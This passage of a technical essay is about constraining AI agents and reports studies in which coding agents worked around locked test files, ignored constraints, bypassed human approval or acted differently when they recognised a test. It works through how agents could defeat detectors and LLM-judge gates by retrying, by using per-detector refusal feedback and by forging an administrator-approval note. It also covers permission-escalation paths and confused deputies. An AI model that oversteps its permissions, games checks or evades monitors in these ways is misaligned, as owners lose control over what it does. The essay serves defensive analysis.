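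Three models took part, each in the product that developers normally use it in: Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. With a plain request and 30 runs per task, Opus got around the locked test in 40% of runs, Sonnet in 66% and GPT-5.4 in 94%. When the bug itself was in the locked file, the rates were higher still. The researchers then added various instructions to the request:

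| Instruction added (bug in the locked file) | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (150 runs per model) | 100% | 89% | 99% |
| Do not edit read-only files (50 runs) | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Do not seek access and create workarounds (50 runs) | 24% | 22% | 94% |
| The same, then report the issue and stop (50 runs) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| If the bug is in a read-only file, stop and report (50 runs) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

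Only an explicit instruction to stop and report brought the rate to zero for every model. The researchers attribute this to the instruction making stopping part of the task. An agent told only not to edit the file still fails its task if it stops.

The rest of the table gives less reason to expect that instructions can control agents. A more explicit prohibition raised GPT-5.4's rate from 46% to 94%. Its wording was ambiguous, as owners' instructions can be, and models sometimes read it as forbidding access to the file but permitting a workaround. By contrast, if a formal policy's meaning and enforcement stay fixed, removing a permission cannot allow an action that the policy already forbade.

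GPT-5.4's rate also fell from 99% to 10% when the user pasted in an error log and asked for a fix without mentioning permissions. The researchers could not explain the drop. When they repeated the plain request on four tasks in another codebase, GPT-5.4 went around the lock in 19 of 20 runs on one task and in none of the 60 runs on the others, so an average over a few tasks is a poor predictor of the rate on the next one.

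The true workaround rate could be above zero even where no workarounds were observed. Including the locked-test tasks, each model had 80 runs under each stop-and-report instruction. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no workaround in 80 independent runs would be (1 − *p*)⁸⁰, which is still 5% when *p* is about 3.7%. The result is therefore compatible with a workaround in one run out of 27. It also applies only to requests like these, with nobody else giving the agent instructions.

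CircumEval's models are now several versions old. Attempts were rare in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, which used models from October 2026, but this doesn't establish that agents have improved, because that study labelled one of its forbidden routes "do not use", whereas a locked file comes with no explanation. Even so, forbidden requests reached the study's test service in 7 of 45 runs without the gate. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than previously released models but was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass human approval.

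Tests may also make the agent look better than it is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of a newer model, Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. An owner who infers cooperation from test results therefore has to allow for this effect without knowing how large the allowance should be.

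Well-meaning people also work around access rules. *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel et al., 2015) draws on interviews and observations of hundreds of medical workers. It describes dozens of ways these trained professionals got past computer security rules to do their jobs, even though they had careers to lose. The study reports no rate to compare with CircumEval's, and a nurse with a patient waiting has a stronger reason to break a rule than an agent with a failing test. But it does suggest that looking for workarounds is a normal response to a rule that blocks legitimate work, and that the owner should sometimes change the rule.

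### Choosing a model for each effect

Whether to treat an agent as an adversary depends as much on what its action can do as on the agent itself. The same billing agent might be treated as merely adaptive when it drafts an invoice and as hostile when it can send money.

The owner usually knows more about the possible damage than about the agent, so the damage is a good place to start. Let *n* be the number of times a month the agent is likely to get past the existing controls, *D* the damage left each time after any repair, and *C* the monthly cost of stronger controls, including the useful work they prevent. If the stronger controls would stop all of these events, they are worth adding when *n* × *D* > *C*.

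Say *C* is $500. If two draft invoices a month go wrong and each takes $30 to correct, the owner should accept the errors. If the agent can send an irreversible payment of $100,000, the controls are worth their cost unless *n* is below 0.005, or about one event in 17 years. A test of 80 runs cannot establish a rate that low. For large, permanent damage, the owner should therefore assume that the agent will find any existing way to cause it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

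For smaller or repairable harm, *n* deserves an estimate, and it depends on three properties of the agent and its setting:

- *Skill.* In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned released model and also as more capable of working around restrictions. A weaker model's good record may reflect what it could not do.
- *Search budget.* An agent with one attempt and a minute to spend is a different risk from one that runs overnight in many copies.
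- *Feedback.* When Zhong and colleagues let models resubmit after seeing which tests had failed, the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38%. Hiding the reason for a refusal is not an obvious improvement, since an agent may mistake a bare refusal for a fault and try to repair it.

Together these give a rule that the owner can apply to each effect in turn, stopping at the first line that fits:

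1. If the principal runs a fixed program that somebody has reviewed, and no outsider can change what it does, treat it as faulty.
2. If the harm would be severe and impossible to undo, treat the agent as hostile, whatever its record.
3. If outsiders can write something that the agent reads, and would gain from the effect, treat it as hostile.
4. If the agent can see a refusal and try again, treat it as adaptive. Most AI agents with tools belong here. Where its skill or search budget is unknown, assume that it has enough to find another path.
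5. Otherwise, treat it as faulty.

The comparison of *n* × *D* with *C* still applies on the third and fourth lines. An owner may accept a small, repairable harm, as long as the guarantee no longer covers it.

The billing company can let the agent draft invoices freely, with a person it can ask when a rate looks wrong and a log it cannot edit. Some customers would like a lower rate, and their emails can reach the agent, so the rates on final invoices need a check that the agent cannot influence. Payments also need such a check, because nobody can reverse them.

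## Recomputing failure rates when failures are sought out

Suppose the billing company buys a detector to guard its final invoices. The detector checks every change the agent proposes and blocks those that look harmful. In the vendor's tests, it missed 1% of harmful changes. That rate does not apply to an agent that keeps trying until something passes, so the company has to recalculate it, and for some mechanisms the new rate is 100%.

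### Checksums and deliberate changes

A checksum is a short number computed from a message. The receiver computes it again, and a mismatch shows that the message changed on the way. CRC-32, a common checksum, is 32 bits long, so it has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values. If noise scrambles a message at random, the chance that the result matches its checksum is about one in 4.3 billion.

WEP, an early encryption standard for Wi-Fi networks, relied on a checksum called CRC-32 to reveal tampering. *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, 2001) showed that an attacker could alter a message and pass the check every time. A WEP sender attached the checksum *c*(*M*) to the message *M*, then encrypted both by flipping some of their bits according to a secret stream. CRC-32 is *linear*, meaning that if *D* marks the bits of the message to flip, then *c*(*M* ⊕ *D*) =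 *c*(*M*) ⊕ *c*(*D*), where ⊕ means flipping the marked bits. An attacker who knew neither the key nor the original message could therefore compute *c*(*D*), flip the bits marked by *D* in the encrypted message and those marked by *c*(*D*) in the encrypted checksum, and send the result on. The receiver would decrypt an altered message with a correct checksum.

To see why, suppose the checksum of two four-bit blocks has a 1 wherever the blocks differ and a 0 elsewhere, so the checksum of 0110 1010 is 1100. Flipping the last bit of the first block gives 0111 1010, whose checksum is 1101. That change flips only the last bit of the checksum, whatever the original message was.

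The figure of one in 4.3 billion was correct for random errors, but these were not the problem because, according to a 2001 talk slide on cypherpunks.ca, a lower layer of the protocol already had a CRC for them.

A non-linear checksum would not have been enough either, because a second attack described by Borisov and colleagues works with any checksum that everybody can compute. An attacker who learns one complete message can recover the secret stream that encrypted it, then reuse the stream to send new messages with correct checksums. The remedy is a *message authentication code*, which is computed from a secret key as well as the message. Without the key, an attacker can do little better than guess. A good 32-bit code therefore restores the one in 4.3 billion chance that an altered message is accepted on each attempt, whichever change the attacker chooses.

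The guarantee now depends on the key staying secret. Most WEP installations used one key for the whole network, and Borisov and colleagues knew of graduate students who had extracted the key just to use unsupported operating systems. If the billing agent can read the key, it can produce a valid code for any invoice.

### Repeated attempts

Few detectors have a flaw as easy to exploit as linearity. Suppose the agent knows nothing about how the detector works and varies its change until one version passes. If each variant independently has a 1% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of *n* variants passes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 tries and 95% for 300. For any small miss rate *β*, about 3/*β* tries give a 95% chance of success.

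*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a version of this formula for an agent whose actions are only sometimes harmful. If a fraction *q* of its actions are violations, the probability that the detector misses at least one violation in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *qβ*)ⁿ. A faulty agent that goes wrong in 1% of its actions has about a 3% chance of getting a harmful action past the detector in 300 actions. With the same detector and miss rate, an agent that spends all 300 actions on harmful attempts has a 95% chance.

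These figures rest on assumptions that can fail in either direction:

- *Every attempt is a new draw.* A deterministic detector always gives the same answer to the same request, so identical retries gain nothing. If the detector is an AI model whose answers vary, even an identical retry gets another chance.
- *Every attempt is equally promising.* In tests described in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), repeating attacks on AI agents raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts at 57% would have reached 82% on the second try and 99% on the sixth. Probably some attacks nearly always worked and others hardly ever did, in which case retries make little difference to either.
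- *Attempts are unlimited.* With a cap of five, the agent's chance is only 4.9%. But the cap has to cover every copy of the agent, because fifty copies with five attempts each have a 92% chance between them.
- *Nobody reacts to refusals.* At a 1% miss rate, the agent collects 99 refusals on average before it succeeds. Suppose a person reviews one refusal in twenty and stops the agent. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of passing and a 4.95% chance of ending the search, so the agent gets through only 17% of the time, however long it is willing to try.
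- *The agent learns nothing along the way.* If refusals show which variants came close, the search can go much faster. In Bleichenbacher's attack on encrypted web connections, the first few successes took most of the queries.

The company can change some of these conditions more easily than it can improve the detector. Halving the miss rate to 0.5% still leaves the agent a 78% chance of getting past the detector at least once in 300 tries, so reviewing a few refusals helps far more.

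### Several layers of checks

The company might instead add two more detectors, each with a 1% miss rate. If the three detectors' misses are independent, a harmful change passes all of them with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, and the chance that at least one of 300 tries succeeds is only 0.03%.

This assumes that the agent learns only whether the whole request passed. Suppose instead that it learns which detector caused each refusal. One detector checks the customer's name, another the amount and the third the written explanation, and the agent can change each part without affecting the others. The agent varies the first part until the first detector accepts it, then keeps that version and moves on to the next part. Each detector takes 100 tries on average, so the agent needs about 300 in total. Its chance of getting past all three within 300 tries rises from 0.03% to 58%, because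 the expected numbers of tries for each detector are now added instead of multiplied.

Wi-Fi Protected Setup let devices join a home network with an eight-digit PIN. Eight digits allow 100 million combinations, but an attacker who used the router's responses needed at most 11,000 attempts. The CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) explains that the responses revealed when the first four digits were right, so an attacker could guess the two halves separately. The first half took at most 10,000 attempts, and the second took at most 1,000 because the last digit was a checksum of the others. Many routers also had no proper lockout after repeated failures.

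Using the same refusal message for all three detectors removes this shortcut. The message can still include a contact for well-meaning agents, while a log that the agent cannot read records which detector triggered the refusal.

Independence between detectors is harder to secure. Ray shows that when a system blocks every change that any detector flags, the individual miss rates imply only that the combined miss rate is no higher than the smallest of them. For the company's three detectors, the combined miss rate could be anything from zero to 1%. It is 1% if every change that fools one detector fools them all. Mistaken refusals can add up, so if each detector wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate changes, the three together wrongly refuse between 2% and 6%.

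*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that accounts for such overlaps. In its example, an agent runs a redaction tool on one file, merges the result with a second file and sends it to an outsider. The first file has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, the second a 20% chance, and the tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the risk of a leak is 27.2%. The worst case over all possible correlations is 30%, so a monitor that blocks at 30% would let the message through if it assumed independence. The gap can be far larger. If the tool has a failure rate of *p* and runs twice on the same file, assuming independence gives a risk of *p*², but a tool that overlooks a name the first time will overlook it again, so the risk stays at *p*.

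Even this worst case takes the tool's 10% failure rate as given. Solko-Breslin and colleagues explicitly assume that failures occur independently of what an attacker does, and they treat checking that assumption as outside the scope of their paper. An attacker who knows which kinds of names the tool misses can use only those.

### Do separate programs fail separately?

Engineers have made the same independence assumption about safety-critical software. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote on the output. If three versions each fail once in a thousand runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same run about three times in a million. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with many versions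 again now that AI models have made programs cheap to write.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that they would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

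Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of those. The Irvine program failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3.

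The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. At least two overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts were hardest.

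The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had less than a year of professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming could still be useful with a more realistic estimate of its reliability. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to proponents of N-version programming who attacked the experiment. Still, a tenfold excess is hard to attribute to chance, and it shows that separate development does not by itself make failures independent.

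Testing cannot easily justify the assumption when failure rates are very low. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify it at the reliability life-critical systems need. Even supporting the company's figure of one in a million with 95% confidence would require about three million harmful test changes with no joint misses.

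And all of those tests would be random. On random inputs, two or more of the 27 programs failed together about once in 800 tests, but someone who knew about the borderline angles could have caused these joint failures at will.

### Dividing a budget between two sites

Where an owner should put defences also depends on whether failures happen by chance or are chosen by an opponent. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the best way to protect several sites from accidents with the best way to protect them from an opponent who picks the target.

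Suppose that, without protection, an incident at the billing company costs $100,000 if it hits payments and $60,000 if it hits invoices. The company has eight days of engineering time, and each day can lower one of these costs by $10,000. Nine out of ten past accidents hit invoices.

Against accidents, a day spent on invoices saves an average of 0.9 × $10,000 = $9,000 per incident, while a day spent on payments saves $1,000. The company should therefore spend six days on invoices, which reduces the cost of an invoice failure to zero, and the last two on payments. An opponent would then choose payments and cause $80,000 of damage. Against an opponent, the company should spend six days on payments and two on invoices, so that an attack on either costs $40,000.

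| Days on payments / invoices | Average cost of an accident | Cost if an opponent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 / 6 (best against accidents) | $8,000 | $80,000 |
| 6 / 2 (best against an opponent) | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 5 / 3 (in proportion to the unprotected costs) | $32,000 | $50,000 |

In general, as in the example, the best policy against chance is to concentrate resources where they have the greatest effect, but an opponent makes it better to spread them to reduce the worst remaining damage. Golany and colleagues found that the common practice of allocating resources proportionally matches neither policy.

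*Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) models an attacker who chooses a target without seeing the defences. The levelled allocation still limits the damage to $40,000 if the attacker does see them, because neither target is worth more to the attacker than the other. The paper also proves that with a single kind of resource, such as engineering days, a larger budget never requires moving existing defences. The company can therefore start levelling with a small budget and add to it later.

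Both papers assume that each unit of resource removes a fixed amount of damage, that the defender knows the figures, and that the opponent wants to do harm. An agent that only wants to finish its task will take the easiest open path, which may not be the most damaging one. The $40,000 is still an upper limit for such an agent, but the record of past accidents no longer works as a forecast, because the agent may turn to payments more often than before once the company protects invoices.

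### Calibrating a gate

An owner who wants a statistical guarantee for an AI agent can use known violations to calibrate the mechanism that constrains it. Ray analyses a kind of reference monitor called a *gate*, which blocks any proposed action whose risk score is at or above a threshold. A judge, often a language model, assigns the scores.

To set the threshold, the owner collects examples of violations and has the judge score them. With 99 examples and a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The guarantee requires the next violation to be *exchangeable* with the examples, meaning that every ordering of the 100 violations is equally likely. The next violation then has a 5% chance of ranking among the lowest five, which is the only way it can score below the threshold and be missed by the gate. The guarantee holds even if the judge is poor, although a poor judge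 will block many legitimate actions to reach the target.

The number of examples limits what the owner can promise. With *n* examples, a new violation has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of scoring lower than all of them. If the target is below that chance, the method blocks every action. A 5% target needs at least 19 examples, and a 0.01% target needs 9,999. If a task has 20 steps and the owner wants at most a 5% risk over the whole task, the simplest method divides the target into 0.25% per step, which needs 399 examples. Ray also gives a method that calibrates on whole tasks and avoids this division.

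In one experiment, Ray had 23 judges score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. Only 35 of the instructions were violations, and calibration used about half of them at a time. With a 5% target, all 23 gates blocked everything. With a 10% target, the gate based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions.

An agent that searches for low-scoring violations breaks exchangeability, because a violation picked for its low score is not equally likely to fall at every rank. Ray calculates how much this can increase the risk if the attacker can alter, within a set limit, what the judge sees but not the action itself. Let *δ* be the calibrated risk for a task of *H* steps, and let *η* be the most that any permitted alteration can add to the miss rate at one step. The risk for the task is then at most *δ* + *Hη*.

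This *η* can be large. Ray added a 16-token note claiming that an administrator had approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the note raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. If *η* is 0.2, a 5% guarantee over five steps rises to 105%, so it no longer limits the failure rate.

The owner can compensate by calibrating each step to a stricter target, *δ*/*H* − *η*. This requires *η* to be smaller than *δ*/*H*, and it requires an upper bound on *η* that holds for every permitted alteration. Testing attacks cannot establish that bound, because a successful attack gives only a lower bound on *η*.

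### When blocking changes what the agent does next

Calibration can mislead an owner even when nobody is attacking the judge, because the agent may react to being blocked. Ray proves this with two imaginary systems, which are easy to adapt to the billing company.

Agents A and B each take two steps, and the first is sometimes a forbidden write to the tax file. With no gate, the second step is harmless for both agents, so their logs look the same. If a gate blocks the first step, A's second step is still harmless, but B sometimes tries another forbidden action. The judge gives every action the same score, so the gate cannot use the scores to tell forbidden actions from harmless ones. To rule out all violations, the gate must block A's first step and both of B's steps.

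Suppose the first step is harmful 10% of the time, and B's second step after a block is harmful half the time. The gate then blocks an average of 0.9 harmless actions per task for A and 1.4 for B. The ungated logs and the judge's scores are identical for the two agents, so nobody could use them to work out which average to expect, however many there were. The company has the same problem if all its records of the billing agent date from before the accountant locked the file.

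The owner has to run the agent with the gate on, as Ray did for 949 AgentDojo tasks with a small agent. A strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. A more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a reduction too small to rule out chance.

Ray also compared runs of the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and 5 succeeded only when it was on. With the lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changed the agent's later behaviour, although ordinary variation between runs may explain some of them. Counting only the attacks that disappeared would credit the lenient gate with preventing 29, but the total fell by only seven.

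## Checking an access-control analysis

Unlike detectors, permissions have no miss rate to recompute. If the billing company keeps its tax rates with a cloud provider, a written policy determines who may change them. Software can prove that no request from the billing agent to change the rates will succeed, so the agent gains nothing by trying a million variants. But the proof covers only the current policy, and it may no longer hold if a request changes that policy.

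An analysis of access control can establish either of two claims. A *single-state check* proves that no forbidden request succeeds under the current permissions. A *reachability check* proves that no sequence of permitted changes to the permissions would let a forbidden request succeed. A report might describe either result as "the agent cannot change the rates". The single-state check covers every possible request, which testing cannot do, but it assumes that the permissions do not change. If the agent can change them, this is an assumption about the agent's behaviour.

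### Two steps to the tax rates

Suppose four identities have access to the company's cloud account. The accountant approves the rates. The loader, a small program, copies approved rates into the live table. The test runner tries out new versions of the billing software, and the agent drafts invoices. Each identity has a list of the others that may act as it, meaning send requests in its name.

| Identity | May change the rates | May act as | May edit the list of |
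|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | No | Test runner | Loader |
| Test runner | No | Nobody else | Loader |
| Loader | Yes | Nobody else | Nobody |
| Accountant | Yes | Loader | All four |

A single-state check tests whether the agent can change the rates now. The agent cannot change them in its own name or as the test runner, and it may not act as anyone else. The check passes, and the result is correct for every request the agent could send at that moment.

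A reachability check also repeats the analysis after each change the agent is permitted to make. It shows that the agent can add itself to the loader's list and then, acting as the loader, change the rates. The policy permits both steps, so telling the agent to respect the system's permissions would not rule them out.

### The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman model

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gave this kind of analysis its standard form. Its model is a table called the *access matrix*, with a row for each subject (a user or a running program), a column for each object (such as a file), and a set of rights in each cell. Subjects also count as objects, so one subject can hold rights over another.

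The table changes only through commands. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. An operation can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, this command lets a file's owner share it:

If *own* is in (owner, file), enter *read* into (friend, file).

A command *leaks* a right if it adds the right to a cell that did not already contain it. A table is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. Leaks are often harmless, since even sharing a file counts as a leak. The analyst therefore has to exclude the people who are allowed to share, or the result will not be very useful.

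Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide the safety question for every system of this kind. Their proof uses the access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A chain of subjects, each owning the next, represents the machine's tape. Each subject's rights over itself record the symbol at that place on the tape, and one extra right marks the machine's position and current state. Each command performs one step of the machine's program, creating a new subject if the machine needs more tape. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. A general safety checker could therefore determine whether any given program will finish, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

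This does not stop an analyst from proving that a particular system is safe. Some restrictions also make the question answerable for a whole class of systems:

- *One operation per command.* With *g* kinds of right, *s* subjects and *o* objects, a search for the shortest leak never has to go beyond *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 commands before the leak itself. For three rights, four subjects and ten objects, that is 166. Harrison and colleagues admitted that such systems are not very realistic, because even creating a file takes two operations, one to create it and one to record its owner.
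- *No creation.* If commands cannot create subjects or objects, the number of possible tables is finite. The search may still take exponential time.
- *One test per command.* The lecture slides *Decidability* (2014) give another case, in which each command tests for a single right and no command destroys anything.

Forbidding removals does not by itself make the question decidable. *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a Purdue University lecture, lists it as undecidable even for systems that only add rights.

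The proof for single-operation commands contained a mistake that went unnoticed for decades. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li traced it to the assumption that removals never matter, and supplied a corrected proof. Removals can matter under the 1976 definition because deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak.

A supplier who offers a complete reachability check should be able to name the restriction that makes it possible. If the agent can create new identities, the owner should ask how many the check accounts for.

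### Sharing and stealing

Another way to make the question answerable is to fix the commands in advance. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warned that simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways, so informal arguments often miss details that an adversary can exploit. The *take-grant model* has only four rules, which Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out:

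1. *Take.* A subject with the take right over something can copy any right that it holds.
2. *Grant.* A subject with the grant right over something can give it any right that the subject holds.
3. *Create.* A subject can create a new subject or object and hold any rights over it.
4. *Remove.* A subject can give up rights that it holds.

Snyder distinguishes two questions about these rules. One, *can share*, is whether a subject could obtain a right if everyone cooperated. When every party is an active subject, the subject can obtain the right if somebody holds it and a chain of take or grant rights links the holder to the subject. The direction of each right in the chain doesn't matter.

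Suppose the agent has the grant right over the accountant, and no other right connects them. The agent can still obtain the accountant's right to change the tax rates, with the accountant's help. The agent creates a mailbox over which it holds both take and grant rights, and gives the accountant the grant right over the mailbox. The accountant then grants the mailbox the right to change the tax rates, and the agent takes that right from the mailbox. If passive objects lie along the chain, the direction of the rights does matter, and Snyder lists the patterns that allow a transfer. An algorithm can check for them in time proportional to the size of the network of rights.

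The *can steal* predicate is true when a subject could obtain a right that its owners refuse to hand over. Snyder proved that an active subject that doesn't already hold the right can steal it exactly when it can acquire the take right over one of the owners. In the mailbox example, nobody has the take right over the accountant, and none of the four rules can create one. The agent can therefore obtain the right to change the rates if the accountant hands it over, but cannot steal it.

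Snyder's definition of "cannot steal" allows for owners who help the thief by mistake. It only forbids them from granting the protected right itself, because an owner "could be duped into participating" in other ways. In one of Snyder's examples, the owner grants the thief the take right over a third party that has the take right over the owner. The thief takes that right from the third party and uses it to take the protected right from the owner.

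An owner should use "can share" if the accountant might do whatever the agent asks, and "can steal" if the accountant will refuse to hand over the right. Neither covers every way to get the information that a right protects. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, distinguish *de jure* transfer, in which a user acquires the authority to read something, from *de facto* transfer. In *de facto* transfer, the user gets the information, usually as a copy and with other people's help, but may be unable to acquire the authority to read it.

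### Choosing whom to trust

Li and Tripunitara's *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* gives the analyst a more flexible way to describe cooperation. Each analysis specifies a set of *trusted* subjects, and the guarantee must hold in every state that the other subjects can bring about. Trusted subjects start no changes in the analysis. Li and Tripunitara expect that any change these subjects do make in practice will leave the system safe.

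Harrison and colleagues had also allowed for trusted subjects, but they deleted them from the matrix before the analysis. Li and Tripunitara point out that this is wrong, because others can use a trusted subject as an intermediary. Suppose the agent has the take right over the accountant. If the analyst deletes the accountant, nobody left in the matrix can change the rates, and the analyst will conclude that the system is safe. In the real system, the agent can take the right to change the rates from the accountant without the accountant doing anything.

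For the billing company, the result depends on which subjects the analyst trusts. If the analyst trusts all four identities, the analysis assumes that none of them starts a change, so the only reachable state is the present one. Checking only the present state is therefore equivalent to a reachability check that trusts everyone, including the agent. If the agent is untrusted, the analysis finds the two-step path. If the accountant is untrusted too, the result is "unsafe" for the uninteresting reason that the accountant can put anyone on any list.

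An identity can be trusted in this analysis only if the agent cannot act as it, rewrite its program or obtain its password. The test runner does not qualify, even though it runs a fixed program that somebody has reviewed, because the agent can act as the test runner and so make any change that the test runner is allowed to make.

Li and Tripunitara also reject the common belief that safety is undecidable whenever owners can share their resources as they please. They give an algorithm that decides safety for an early scheme of this kind, by Graham and Denning, in time that grows with the cube of the input's size.

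### What Zelkova checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs single-state checks on a very large scale. An AWS policy is a list of statements. Each statement allows or denies certain principals certain actions on certain resources, and can set conditions such as a range of network addresses. A policy grants a request if at least one statement allows it and none denies it.

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, a tool that turns such a policy into a logical formula:

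(*A*₁ or *A*₂ or …) and not (*D*₁ or *D*₂ or …)

Each *A* is true if the request matches a particular "allow" statement, and each *D* is true if it matches a particular "deny" statement. The variables are the request's sender, action, resource, and any conditions.

To check a policy, the user writes a second policy that sets the limit on what the first should permit. Zelkova then gives both policies, as formulas, to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. If the solver proves that no possible request is permitted by the first policy but not by the second, the first policy stays within the limit.

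Backes and colleagues describe a policy for a university course folder that allows everybody to read the folder but denies students access to the exam answers. A test with a student's account would show the answers correctly withheld. But the denial applies only to students, so any stranger can read the answers. Another policy appears to accept messages from only one source, but its condition applies only if the request specifies a source, so a request that omits it also passes.

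In 2018, AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. In a sample of a million questions, 99% took less than 160 milliseconds. Zelkova returns "unknown" if it cannot interpret part of a policy or if the solver runs out of time. An owner who wants a guarantee should treat "unknown" as a failed check.

A request often falls under several policies, and combining their separate results can give the wrong answer. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a storage folder whose policy grants access to another company account but names no user in that account. A user there can access the folder only if the account's own policy passes the permission on. If the folder's policy is checked separately for that user, it appears to refuse the request.

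Barnett and colleagues built a model of how the policies work together, and it matched AWS's real decision software on all of about 1,500 test cases. A program that followed AWS's public documentation differed from the software in two unusual situations, so an analysis based on that documentation could have been wrong in those situations even if its logic was correct. AWS has since improved the documentation.

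These tools examine only the permissions they are given, so the owner has to run them again to cover later changes. AWS Config, a monitoring service, calls Zelkova after a policy changes, and a fast agent may already have used its new access by then. Barnett and colleagues describe an internal Amazon tool that checks proposed changes to organisation-wide policies before applying them, so the changes it handles do not take effect unchecked. Rules in other policy languages, such as Amazon's Cedar, and rules about an AI agent's tool calls also need a check on who can change them.

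### Searching through several changes

In *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, Shevrin and Margalit (2023) built a tool that uses model checking to look for sequences of changes. Model checking explores the states a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. In their model, the attacker starts with the credentials of at least one identity and knows what the cloud account contains. Whenever the attacker can rewrite a policy, the new version is as permissive as possible.

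This adversary model fits an AI agent well, except that the owner gives the agent its first credentials, so it doesn't have to steal them. The agent may know less about the account than the model assumes, but it can learn a lot if it has time to explore.

In Shevrin and Margalit's main example, a policy forbids a department's administrator to change its own permissions, and the administrator is not supposed to access another department's files. Each permission looks reasonable on its own, but together they let the administrator reach the files in five steps, through a new identity that the prohibition does not cover.

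A security team at a large financial institution tried the tool on cloud settings that were not yet in use, covering about 100 accounts with around 300 relevant resources each. The team asked 141 questions about who could reach particular data or message queues, and the tool found at least one path for 99 of them. About 60% of the paths had only one step, and some of these gave access that the identity was supposed to have. Only two paths had five steps. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing, and changing a single policy usually closed most of the paths to a target.

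One fault was a policy that somebody had apparently copied from another account without updating all the account numbers. Its explicit denial applied to an identity in the old account, so it had no effect in the new one.

The search was fast enough for routine use. In tests with faults planted in single accounts of 200 to 700 resources, the faster version of the tool found every path of up to five steps in less than 40 seconds. It took about six and a half minutes to find a two-step path among 80 accounts.

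A result of "no path" means only that the search found no path within its limits. Shevrin and Margalit stopped the search at ten steps and left out the part of the algorithm that could have ruled out longer paths. They report that the target was unreachable in all 42 cases, but the search alone did not establish this. The model also allows for only a fixed number of new resources and includes only the methods of gaining permissions that its builders put in, so the guarantee does not cover an agent that discovers a new method.

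### Confused deputies

Even a perfect reachability check can miss an effect if it looks only at permissions. Suppose the loader collects new rates from a shared folder where the agent can save files. If the agent saves a file with the wrong rates, the loader copies them into the live table. Nobody's permissions have changed, and the agent still has no right to change the rates.

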